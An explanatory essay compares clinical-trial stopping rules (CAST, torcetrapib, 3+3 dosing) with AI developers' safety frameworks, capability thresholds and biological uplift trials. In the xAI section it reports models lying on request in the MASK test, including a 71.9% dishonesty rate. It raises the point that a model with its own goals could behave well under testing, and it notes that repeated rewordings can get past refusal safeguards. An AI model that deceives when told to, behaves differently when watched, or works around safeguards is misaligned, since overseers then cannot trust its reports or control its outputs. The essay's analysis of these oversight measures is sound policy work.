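After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These patients are about four times as likely to die. In the 1980s, two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well. Many doctors prescribed them believing they would save lives, although no trial had shown that they did.

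The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients, starting in June 1987. They first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, the third being moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats, the surrogate measure, fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial, where they received either the drug that had suppressed them or a placebo.

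The investigators had designed a one-sided test for benefit only. Before enrolment began, the monitoring board made the standard for benefit stricter and added a matching boundary for harm. Its members called the harm boundary "advisory" because they did not want to be bound by it, and they did not expect to need it.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The rough formula above gives a z of 16 ÷ √22, or 3.4. The board decided that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number expected, were too few to act on. It chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs, and planned to meet again in six months.

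DeMets and Friedman say that these figures would have crossed the advisory boundary but were incomplete, because some deaths had not yet reached the database. The full count, 22 deaths on the drugs and 10 on the placebo, would not have crossed it. An automatic rule would have halted the trial based on figures that overstated the difference between the groups, although later deaths showed that halting would still have been right.

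An O'Brien-Fleming boundary based on the 425 sudden deaths that the investigators first expected would have required an excess of about 40 deaths when only 22 people had died, so it could not have stopped the trial at that point. A boundary that protects well against premature claims of success can be much too slow to detect harm.

By January 1989 the results had become more extreme. The board learned in March which group was taking the drugs, asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths, and in April recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests caused by arrhythmia,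 but there were 33 among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. At least 11 of the 33 came after the September figures.

The board let moricizine continue because few patients had taken it and the early trend slightly favoured it. The investigators changed the design so that the first two weeks also had a placebo group. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in those two weeks. This difference did not cross the boundary for harm, and the board voted to continue for three months. In July the counts were 15 and 3, and the board recommended stopping.

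A stopping rule tied to the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, would never have given a warning, because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as doctors wanted.

### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer developed the drug torcetrapib to raise HDL cholesterol by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In a trial called ILLUMINATE, investigators gave torcetrapib and a statin to 7,533 patients at high risk of heart disease, and a placebo and the same statin to another 7,534. They planned to follow the patients for an average of four and a half years.

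Pfizer stopped ILLUMINATE, its trial of torcetrapib, in December 2006 on the monitoring board's advice, after a median follow-up of 550 days. *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) reported 82 deaths by then among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, which gives a z-score of about 2.7. The trial was roughly a third complete, and at that stage an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would require a z-score of about 3.5 to claim benefit. The board recommended stopping on weaker evidence than that, consistent with the principle that stopping a trial for harm requires less proof than claiming benefit.

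The final results are in the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010):

| | Torcetrapib and statin | Statin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL after a year (mg/dl) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL after a year (mg/dl) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Rise in systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Major cardiovascular events | 6.2% | 5.0% |
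| Deaths from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |

HDL rose by about 72% and LDL fell by about 25%. Based on the evidence from statins, that fall in LDL should have prevented more than a tenth of the major events. Instead, the rate of major events was 25% higher and the death rate was 58% higher. So even LDL, which had been validated across trials, failed to predict the effect of a drug with a different mechanism.

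Researchers still disagree about why. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, attribute it to effects unrelated to cholesterol. They took 95 blood proteins that torcetrapib had altered and used natural genetic differences between people to estimate what each protein does. The changes in four of these proteins would be expected to raise blood pressure, as the drug did. But blood pressure can't be the whole explanation, because in ILLUMINATE 0.9% of the patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 points died, compared with 1.5% of the others.

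*High-Density Lipoprotein* takes the opposite view, arguing that it is implausible that side effects cancelled a 75% fall in deaths from the higher HDL and then caused an increase. This argument is weak because it assumes that raising HDL saves lives, which was the point in question. The paper's other evidence is better. A related drug, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. According to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 40% with no significant effect on major cardiac events.

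Both sides may be right, because they explain different things. The dalcetrapib results suggest that raising HDL does little good, and the protein study suggests how torcetrapib also did harm.

In both trials, doctors had been persuaded by a real correlation, since people with extra heartbeats or low HDL are more likely to die. But that correlation compares different people, while a trigger for stopping has to track what happens when something changes. The change may shift the marker without affecting the harm, or it may cause harm in a way the marker doesn't reflect. Only trials that measure the harm itself can rule this out. AI test scores are also surrogates, and nobody has run equivalent trials for them.

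### Dose-finding with the 3+3 rule

One common kind of trial does stop by a fixed rule, on very little data. Before doctors can test whether a new cancer drug works, they have to find a dose that patients can stand. Many use a procedure called 3+3. They give a low dose to three patients and watch them, usually for three or four weeks, for dose-limiting toxicity, meaning side effects so severe that the protocol counts them against the dose. Then they follow these steps:

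1. If none of the three has such a reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose.
2. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The dose goes up only if none of the new three reacts.
3. If two or more patients at a dose react, escalation stops. The highest tolerated dose is then normally the one below.

The rule is statistically crude. Let *p* be the true chance that a patient has a severe reaction at a given dose. The doctors go higher if none of the first three reacts, or if exactly one does and none of the next three, so

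P(escalate) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

At a dose that would seriously harm half of all patients, the chance that the doctors don't stop is 0.125 + 0.375 × 0.125, or about 17%. At a dose that would seriously harm only a tenth, they still stop 9% of the time, and at one that would harm 30%, they stop about half the time. The measure is also rough, because it counts any sufficiently severe reaction as one event, and a doctor often has to judge whether the drug or the cancer caused it.

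Doctors accept these error rates partly because a false stop does little harm. The drug normally goes on to the next trial at a somewhat lower dose, and later researchers can test a higher one. The harm from a missed stop is also limited, because the doses go up in steps and only a few patients receive each dose before the next decision. Statisticians have long objected that the rule tends to lead to doses that are too low, and have proposed better methods that combine the results from all the doses. Many doctors have kept 3+3 anyway because they can apply it at the bedside without a computer.

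The other reason is that toxicity is the harm itself. A patient whose liver fails after a dose has been harmed, and no one needs to show that the reaction predicts anything else. CAST's board had thousands of patients and far better statistics, but it had to count deaths to detect the harm, because heartbeat measurements would not have revealed it.

Stopping rules work only if the harm appears before the next people are exposed. In London in 2006, doctors gave the experimental antibody TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, one after another, within a couple of hours. All six became critically ill the same day. The first volunteer's reaction would have been reason enough to stop, but it came too late to protect the others. Many newer cancer drugs raise the same problem over a longer period. Patients take them for months or years, and some of the worst side effects appear well after the first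 month, when a 3+3 trial has already moved on to higher doses.

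## Company policies: from fixed test scores to argued judgements

Most AI developers describe in words the abilities that would worry them, and their own staff judge whether a model has those abilities. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and xAI, which develops Grok, put test scores in their policies instead. Outsiders can check a score, so they can more easily compare what these two companies promised with what happened later.

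### Magic's coding trigger

LiveCodeBench is a public benchmark of problems from coding contests. Its makers keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Magic promised to act if one of its models scored above 50% on the benchmark at the end of a training run. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve such policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Magic would then adopt a full set of tests for dangerous abilities, with planned safeguards, before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the tests weren't ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were.

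The score was a sign that Magic was catching up with the best coding models. It did not measure danger, and one of the dangers on Magic's list, help with making a pandemic agent, has little to do with programming contests. But a trigger for more testing doesn't need much of a harm model, because if it goes off too early, the company only runs some tests sooner than necessary. Similarly, a false stop in a 3+3 cancer trial only leads to a somewhat lower dose.

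The halt is more unusual. Magic set in advance the number that would trigger it and the condition for restarting, which makes it the closest equivalent to a reactor trip in any of the twelve policies. But it protects only against building a strong model before anyone has worked out how to test it.

Magic also described what real danger would look like, sometimes with numbers. One example is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find a new zero-day, a software flaw that nobody has had a chance to fix. Another is a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. These capabilities are much closer to harm than a coding score is, but no standard benchmark measures them.

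Other developers' models now score far above 50%. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that MAI-Thinking-1, which it ranks among the strongest models of similar size, scored 87.7% on the benchmark's sixth version. A score of 50% therefore no longer marks the frontier of coding. A company that kept the old trigger would err on the side of caution, because it would have to test nearly every serious model it built.

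### xAI's limits for release

xAI used scores to decide whether a model was fit for release. The draft policy that xAI (2025) published in February 2025 listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, with an example limit for each. The last column below adds results from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Test | Example limit | Scores xAI gave for comparison | Grok 4.20, safeguards off |
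|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best model 35.4% | 54% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% | 91% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | Human experts 79% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench (finding a mistake in a protocol) | 20% | Average expert 38.4% | Not reported |
| Cybench (40 professional hacking challenges) | 30% | Best model 35% | 53% |
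| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% | 91% |

xAI chose these tests to measure how far a model could help with mass violence, and has since said that it puts biology first because biological weapons could do the most harm. It gave no reason for the limits themselves, such as why virology should be 15% and not 10% or 25%. They were placeholders, and xAI intended to choose the real figures later.

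Existing models had already exceeded four of the six limits when xAI set them. That makes sense only if the limits apply to a model with its safeguards on, so that each refusal lowers the score. The draft suggested this without stating it explicitly, since it treated safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. It also allowed an exception where the benefits of a release outweighed the risks on a particular benchmark, for instance because a model helped defenders more than attackers.

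In August, xAI (2025) released its actual policy, which dropped all six earlier limits and set two others. A model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark.

The first limit is based on a partial harm model. xAI had worked with outside experts to identify steps that a person making a biological or chemical weapon would have to get through, such as obtaining restricted materials, and it set out to block help with those steps. However, nothing connects 1 in 20 with an amount of risk. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried twenty rewordings would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes the related objection that a user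 who finds one reliable way round the safeguards can use it every time, however well the model does on a fixed list of questions.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the instructions push it to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI included the test because a tendency to deceive might make people more likely to lose control of an AI system. According to the blog post, however, lying on request has little to do with a model pursuing its own goals, and a model with such goals could behave well in the test. The post also notes that evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

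Six days after the date on the policy, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released the model, explaining that people would use it mainly for programming, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". xAI did not mention the policy's limit, which had no exception for coding models.

xAI may even have been right about the danger, which shows how little a limit without a harm model can do. Nobody could point to a harm that became more likely at 71.9% than at 49%, so the company lost no argument by ignoring the number. A plant owner who ran a reactor above its safety limit would have to explain away the experiments on heated rods.

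xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the policy in December to comply with California's law. Grok 4.20, released the following spring, met the one on honesty, at 27%. Its hacking score was well above the old example limit, but xAI reasoned that the model did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and so did not add substantially to the risk. This standard gets looser whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

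In June 2026 xAI dropped the remaining numbers too. The framework it now applies (xAI, 2026) calls for risk tiers, estimates of probability and severity, and safety margins, but gives no figures for any of them. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards. One of the policy's thresholds was a score. If a model succeeded on 50% of a listed set of tasks, Anthropic would treat it as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

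The company also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that this sentence had disappeared by March 2025, and they found no similar commitment in four other companies' policies. The commitment mattered because a company that has spent its money on the assumption that training will continue may be unable to afford a pause.

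Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, replacing the score with descriptions of abilities. In version 2.2, from 2025, the first biological threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon. The first threshold for AI research is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company set no threshold for cyberattacks and said it would assess the risk as it went along.

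The policy still committed Anthropic to stopping, in stages. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve interim measures offering the same level of assurance. If those were not good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was adequate.

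Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough below a threshold. This guards against the most obvious abuse of a vague threshold, treating a lack of clear evidence as permission to continue. It also led Anthropic in 2025 to apply stricter biological safeguards to a model before the company knew whether the model needed them.

In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest measures are in the second group. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. In place of the promise, it publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risk from its models. Outside experts review some of these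 reports.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Governments had done less than Anthropic had expected in 2023. Some of the security measures it had planned for later models were probably more than any company could achieve alone. The thresholds were also more ambiguous than it had hoped. Models did well enough on quick tests that Anthropic could no longer show the risk was low, but the slower studies that might show the risk was high took too long.

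The argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The argument about ambiguity concerns measurement. It is accurate about what happens to a threshold without a validated harm model, but it gives no reason why ambiguity should favour continuing. When regulators could not say how a reactor pipe would break, they assumed the worst, and relaxed that assumption once experiments allowed it.

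Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a definite threshold, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer names in advance the evaluations that would show a model has passed a threshold, and instead calls for a compelling argument. An argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, and the company is less likely to be stuck with a benchmark that newer models have made useless. But nobody outside the company can say beforehand which result would make Anthropic stop, and the people who judge whether the argument is compelling mostly work there.

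### Safety buffers and early warnings

Developers test models at intervals, so a model could become dangerous between one test and the next. To allow for this, they set the trigger below the level that concerns them, leaving a gap called a safety buffer.

Anthropic's first policy is unusual in stating the size of its buffer. The company measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It would test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. If a model would reach the level of concern at an effective compute of *C*, the tests should give a warning from *C*/6 upwards. A model just below *C*/6 at one test will have grown to at most 4 × *C*/6, or about two-thirds of *C*, by the next, so the second test gives the warning before the model reaches *C*.

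The arithmetic is sound, but the buffer was set at sixfold because it had to be larger than the fourfold testing interval. The choice used no information about weapons or attackers. To use the buffer properly, the testers would also have to design a test that models begin to pass at one-sixth of *C*, and nobody knew where *C* was or how quickly dangerous abilities grow as models approach it. By contrast, engineers set the margin for a reactor trip from the measured errors of the detector and the speed of the accident.

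Effective compute also leaves out improvements that developers make after training, such as better tools and prompts. To cover these, Anthropic at first required new tests every three months. In version 2.2 of its policy, it changed the interval to six months and explained that it had no way to estimate the effect of such improvements more precisely. Naver, a South Korean developer, planned to test quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. METR found that nine of the twelve policies address when or how often to test.

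Google DeepMind built its policy around early warnings. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets them by tracing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and asking what minimum abilities a model would need. In its first framework, in May 2024, it planned to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The tests were meant to trigger an alert before a model reached a critical level, with an "adequate" buffer of no stated size. A sixfold buffer like Anthropic's would have left no margin, because a model just below the alert threshold at one test could have reached the critical level by the next.

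When a model set off the alert, DeepMind would draw up a response plan. Like Magic's, this alert can be fairly crude because it leads to a closer look rather than a halt. The next step is harder, because someone must decide whether the model has reached the critical level itself.

By version 3.0 of the framework, DeepMind had defined the biological level as giving people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. The definition of the threshold therefore includes a harm model. This is better in principle than a test score with no connection to harm, but nobody can tell whether an AI model has crossed the threshold without estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

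A model that crosses a critical level can still go ahead if DeepMind judges the remaining risk acceptable. Its security may count as adequate if it matches what other developers provide for similar models, which is another standard that competitors can lower.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the people who decide

OpenAI also starts with quick automated tests and sets indicative thresholds for them in advance. A model that reaches one may have a dangerous ability, so experts examine it more closely. The ability itself is again defined in words. In biology, a model rates as High if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because OpenAI then cannot excuse a new model by pointing to what rivals' chatbots already provide.

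A panel of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders make the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The policy is stricter for models rated Critical, the level above High. If OpenAI judges from the evidence that a model is Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI had no such model when it wrote the policy, but in 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for cyber capability.

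AI companies have mostly kept the discretion that clinical trials allow, but not the boundary fixed in advance or the committee with no financial stake in the result. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists internal councils at Google and, at OpenAI, an advisory group that reports to management and to a committee of the board.

### What outside reviewers found

Of the twelve policies in the December 2025 edition of METR's survey, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability in tests. All twelve provide for changing the policy.

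The count of halting conditions is generous, since it includes xAI's limit on dishonesty, which the company had already exceeded, and DeepMind's examples of when a risk would be acceptable. METR set out to record what companies had written rather than how binding it was. METR (2025) also noted in its March edition that there was no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is, even though the policies exist to keep risk at such a level.

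In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

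Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study's criterion was a tolerance stated in terms of probability and severity, but the policies mostly used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions. This tolerance is the missing *R\**, and without it even a perfect harm model could not yield a capability threshold.

The scores depend on what the graders thought worth including. They work at SaferAI, an organization that promotes stricter risk management, and took their standard from an earlier paper led by one of them. A company can also do better or worse in practice than its documents suggest. But the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the weights, because anyone can check whether a policy states a probability. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.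 If a policy never stated a risk tolerance, readers have no original level to compare later versions with.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the views in it are their own. They reviewed five company policies dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and criticised the companies for writing as if they knew more than they did. A test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, yet several companies treated it as the ability itself. They argue that none of the companies properly allowed for the possibility that a dangerous model would go unnoticed.

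OpenAI has since accepted part of this criticism, which addressed the first version of its policy. The second version explicitly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. But OpenAI doesn't say how far above that bound the true ability might be, which a developer needs to do if it takes the bound seriously.

Collman and colleagues object even more strongly to what the companies left out. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. The MIRI writers think this is backwards, since a poorly understood risk should make the estimate of total risk larger and more uncertain. They want companies to estimate the whole risk, including an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefit.

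None of the five policies provided for such probabilities. The writers suspect the companies feared that an honest total would alarm investors and politicians. A less cynical explanation is that the companies had no evidence good enough to support a number, and that a figure such as 0.1% would have made their guesses look more reliable than they were. Collman and colleagues answer that a company should publish its guess anyway and revise it as it learns more.

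Their argument is stronger on this point, because a company that continues has already judged the risk small enough, whether or not it writes the number down. The NRC's estimates of pipe breaks also began as expert opinion, and publishing them let later researchers check them. But an AI developer that published a probability of catastrophe would have far less to test it against.

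## Biological weapons: test scores, laboratory trials and missing data

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compared six AI companies' policies and found slight variations on one biological threshold: whether a model can significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. Nobody can test this directly, because a full test would mean helping people to make a weapon. Researchers have used substitutes, starting with written questions and moving gradually towards trials with people in a laboratory.

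### Answering questions about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI used for one of its example limits, has 279 questions about practical laboratory problems, 172 of them with images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the hardest version, a model has to pick every correct statement from a list and none of the wrong ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

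Anthropic used that average as its limit for the test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded the limit in early 2025, but Anthropic still released the model with its ordinary safeguards. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the developer's report on its tests of the model), Anthropic called the test saturated because even the older model had beaten the experts. Scores have kept rising. Anthropic reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. GPT-5.5 reached about 52% in April 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which attempts to derive common limits for the industry.

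A high score shows that a model can answer questions experts wrote in technical language, but not that it can help a novice, who might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The test was useful mainly while models scored poorly, because a model that can't answer such questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory.

### Writing plans for an attack

RAND, an American research institute, then tested people by having teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Each team had up to seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable, and RAND concluded in 2024 that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". It also cautioned that the results were sensitive to who was on each team.

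OpenAI ran a similar experiment with people working alone and found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to a statistical correction that made it harder for any difference to count as significant. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies tested whether people could find information, which is much easier than making a weapon.

Such trials remained rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The comparison evidently left out OpenAI's earlier experiment.

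Anthropic has run a different kind of trial for each of two thresholds, and the results are easy to confuse. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training. In its trial, participants, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25% of the marks. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant made critical mistakes.

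According to Anthropic's threat analysis, uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Unusually, these limits came from some kind of harm model. But the system card omits the analysis behind them, and Anthropic says there that it is not sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. Its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model that nobody has been able to check against real events.

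The limits are also fragile. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same plans would have put Opus 4 exactly at 2.8. And with a control group at 25%, a perfect score is only 4 times as high, so no model could have reached 5. (Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have been out of reach too if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.)

The other trial concerns a higher threshold, which at the time meant substantial help to a state weapons programme. Experts with doctorates wrote a detailed protocol for a difficult virology task. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, experts with that model scored 1.97 times as high as a control group, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4. They averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures,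 would be an important signal of growing ability.

Anthropic called both limits highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. It added that success on paper may correlate poorly with success in a laboratory. The text of the card omits the number of experts who took part. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so a result of 1.97 may not really differ from 2. They also list the 1.82 beside the lower threshold, but Anthropic compared that threshold with a planning result of 2.53.

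Opus 4.5 raised experts' average score by about 33 points over the control group's, 50% more than the 22 points Opus 4 added, but the ratio of assisted to control scores was only slightly higher. The experts who tested Opus 4.5 and their control group had four days, twice as long as in the Opus 4 trial, and the published figures imply that the control average rose from about 27% to 34%. Anthropic would need a harm model to decide whether to set a limit on the ratio or on the difference in points.

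### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized laboratory trial run by Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. It involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus but did not involve a dangerous one.

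The investigators randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

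With only nine successes, the trial's estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

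The other results lean slightly towards AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more of the AI group got that far. Pooling all the tasks afterwards gave an estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Active Site had chosen these models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the virology test. Those scores are surrogate endpoints, and the trial was an early check on whether they predict results in a laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became somewhat less confident in AI, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

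Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is to someone who can't spot its mistakes, or that the participants may have failed to draw out what the models could do. The second explanation has some support, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the investigators could test this.

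The trial leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. The investigators warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides only one data point. Researchers would need many such trials, using models with different scores, to learn how much danger comes with another ten points on a benchmark. Each trial takes months, and by the time this one appeared in February 2026, developers had already released stronger models.

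### Acting because nobody can rule the danger out

Developers have had to decide without that evidence. Anthropic has mainly relied on the rule-out standard, under which a company acts as if a model has crossed a threshold unless the evidence shows that it has not. Most of Anthropic's biological tests were "rule-out" tests, which a model passes only if it is too weak to be a concern. A "rule-in" test is meant to show that a model is dangerous, and is much harder to build because it usually requires a trial with people.

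In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without them. It compared both models with several limits:

| Test | Limit | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 55% and 64% | 83% and 72% |
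| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The results were ambiguous for both models. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range in the planning trial and well below the limit on weapons questions, but one of its virology scores was high enough to rule the danger in. Sonnet 4 outscored the virologists, and its scores on the long tasks were too high to rule the danger out. Anthropic nevertheless judged that it could rule out the lower threshold for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. Expert testers' reports also influenced the decision.

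Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. A longer Anthropic report explains that the company wanted them ready before they were required and expected to improve them with use. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that the tests supported the decision if the question was whether Anthropic could rule out the danger, but that they came nowhere near showing that Opus 4 would help someone build a weapon.

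OpenAI similarly applied the safeguards for its High biology threshold to GPT-5 later in 2025 as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. It treated GPT-5.5 as High too.

The rule-out standard shifts the burden of proof. Suppose tests suggest a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards only if a crossing is more likely than not would not add them, but a company that adds them unless the chance is below 5% would. The stricter company is better protected if the model has crossed the threshold undetected, but it knows no more about how many people the model endangers or whether the threshold is in the right place.

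Anthropic could act on doubt in 2025 without much disruption because it responded by adding filters and security. The filters use some extra computing and may occasionally block a legitimate question. A halt would be far more disruptive. Such doubt has since become normal. Anthropic now treats its main new models as past the lower threshold, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between these releases.

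In May 2025, doubt about the lower threshold was enough to make Anthropic act. Despite similar doubt about the upper threshold, it has since concluded that three models did not cross it. In November 2025, it said that ruling out the upper threshold for Opus 4.5 was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had limited access to information about state programmes and how they might use a model. For Claude Mythos 5, it called the question "a much less clear judgment" than before. In September 2026, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of another Anthropic system card, gives part of the reason for the different treatment: since February 2026, the company's policy has put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out limits and more on overall assessments of risk.

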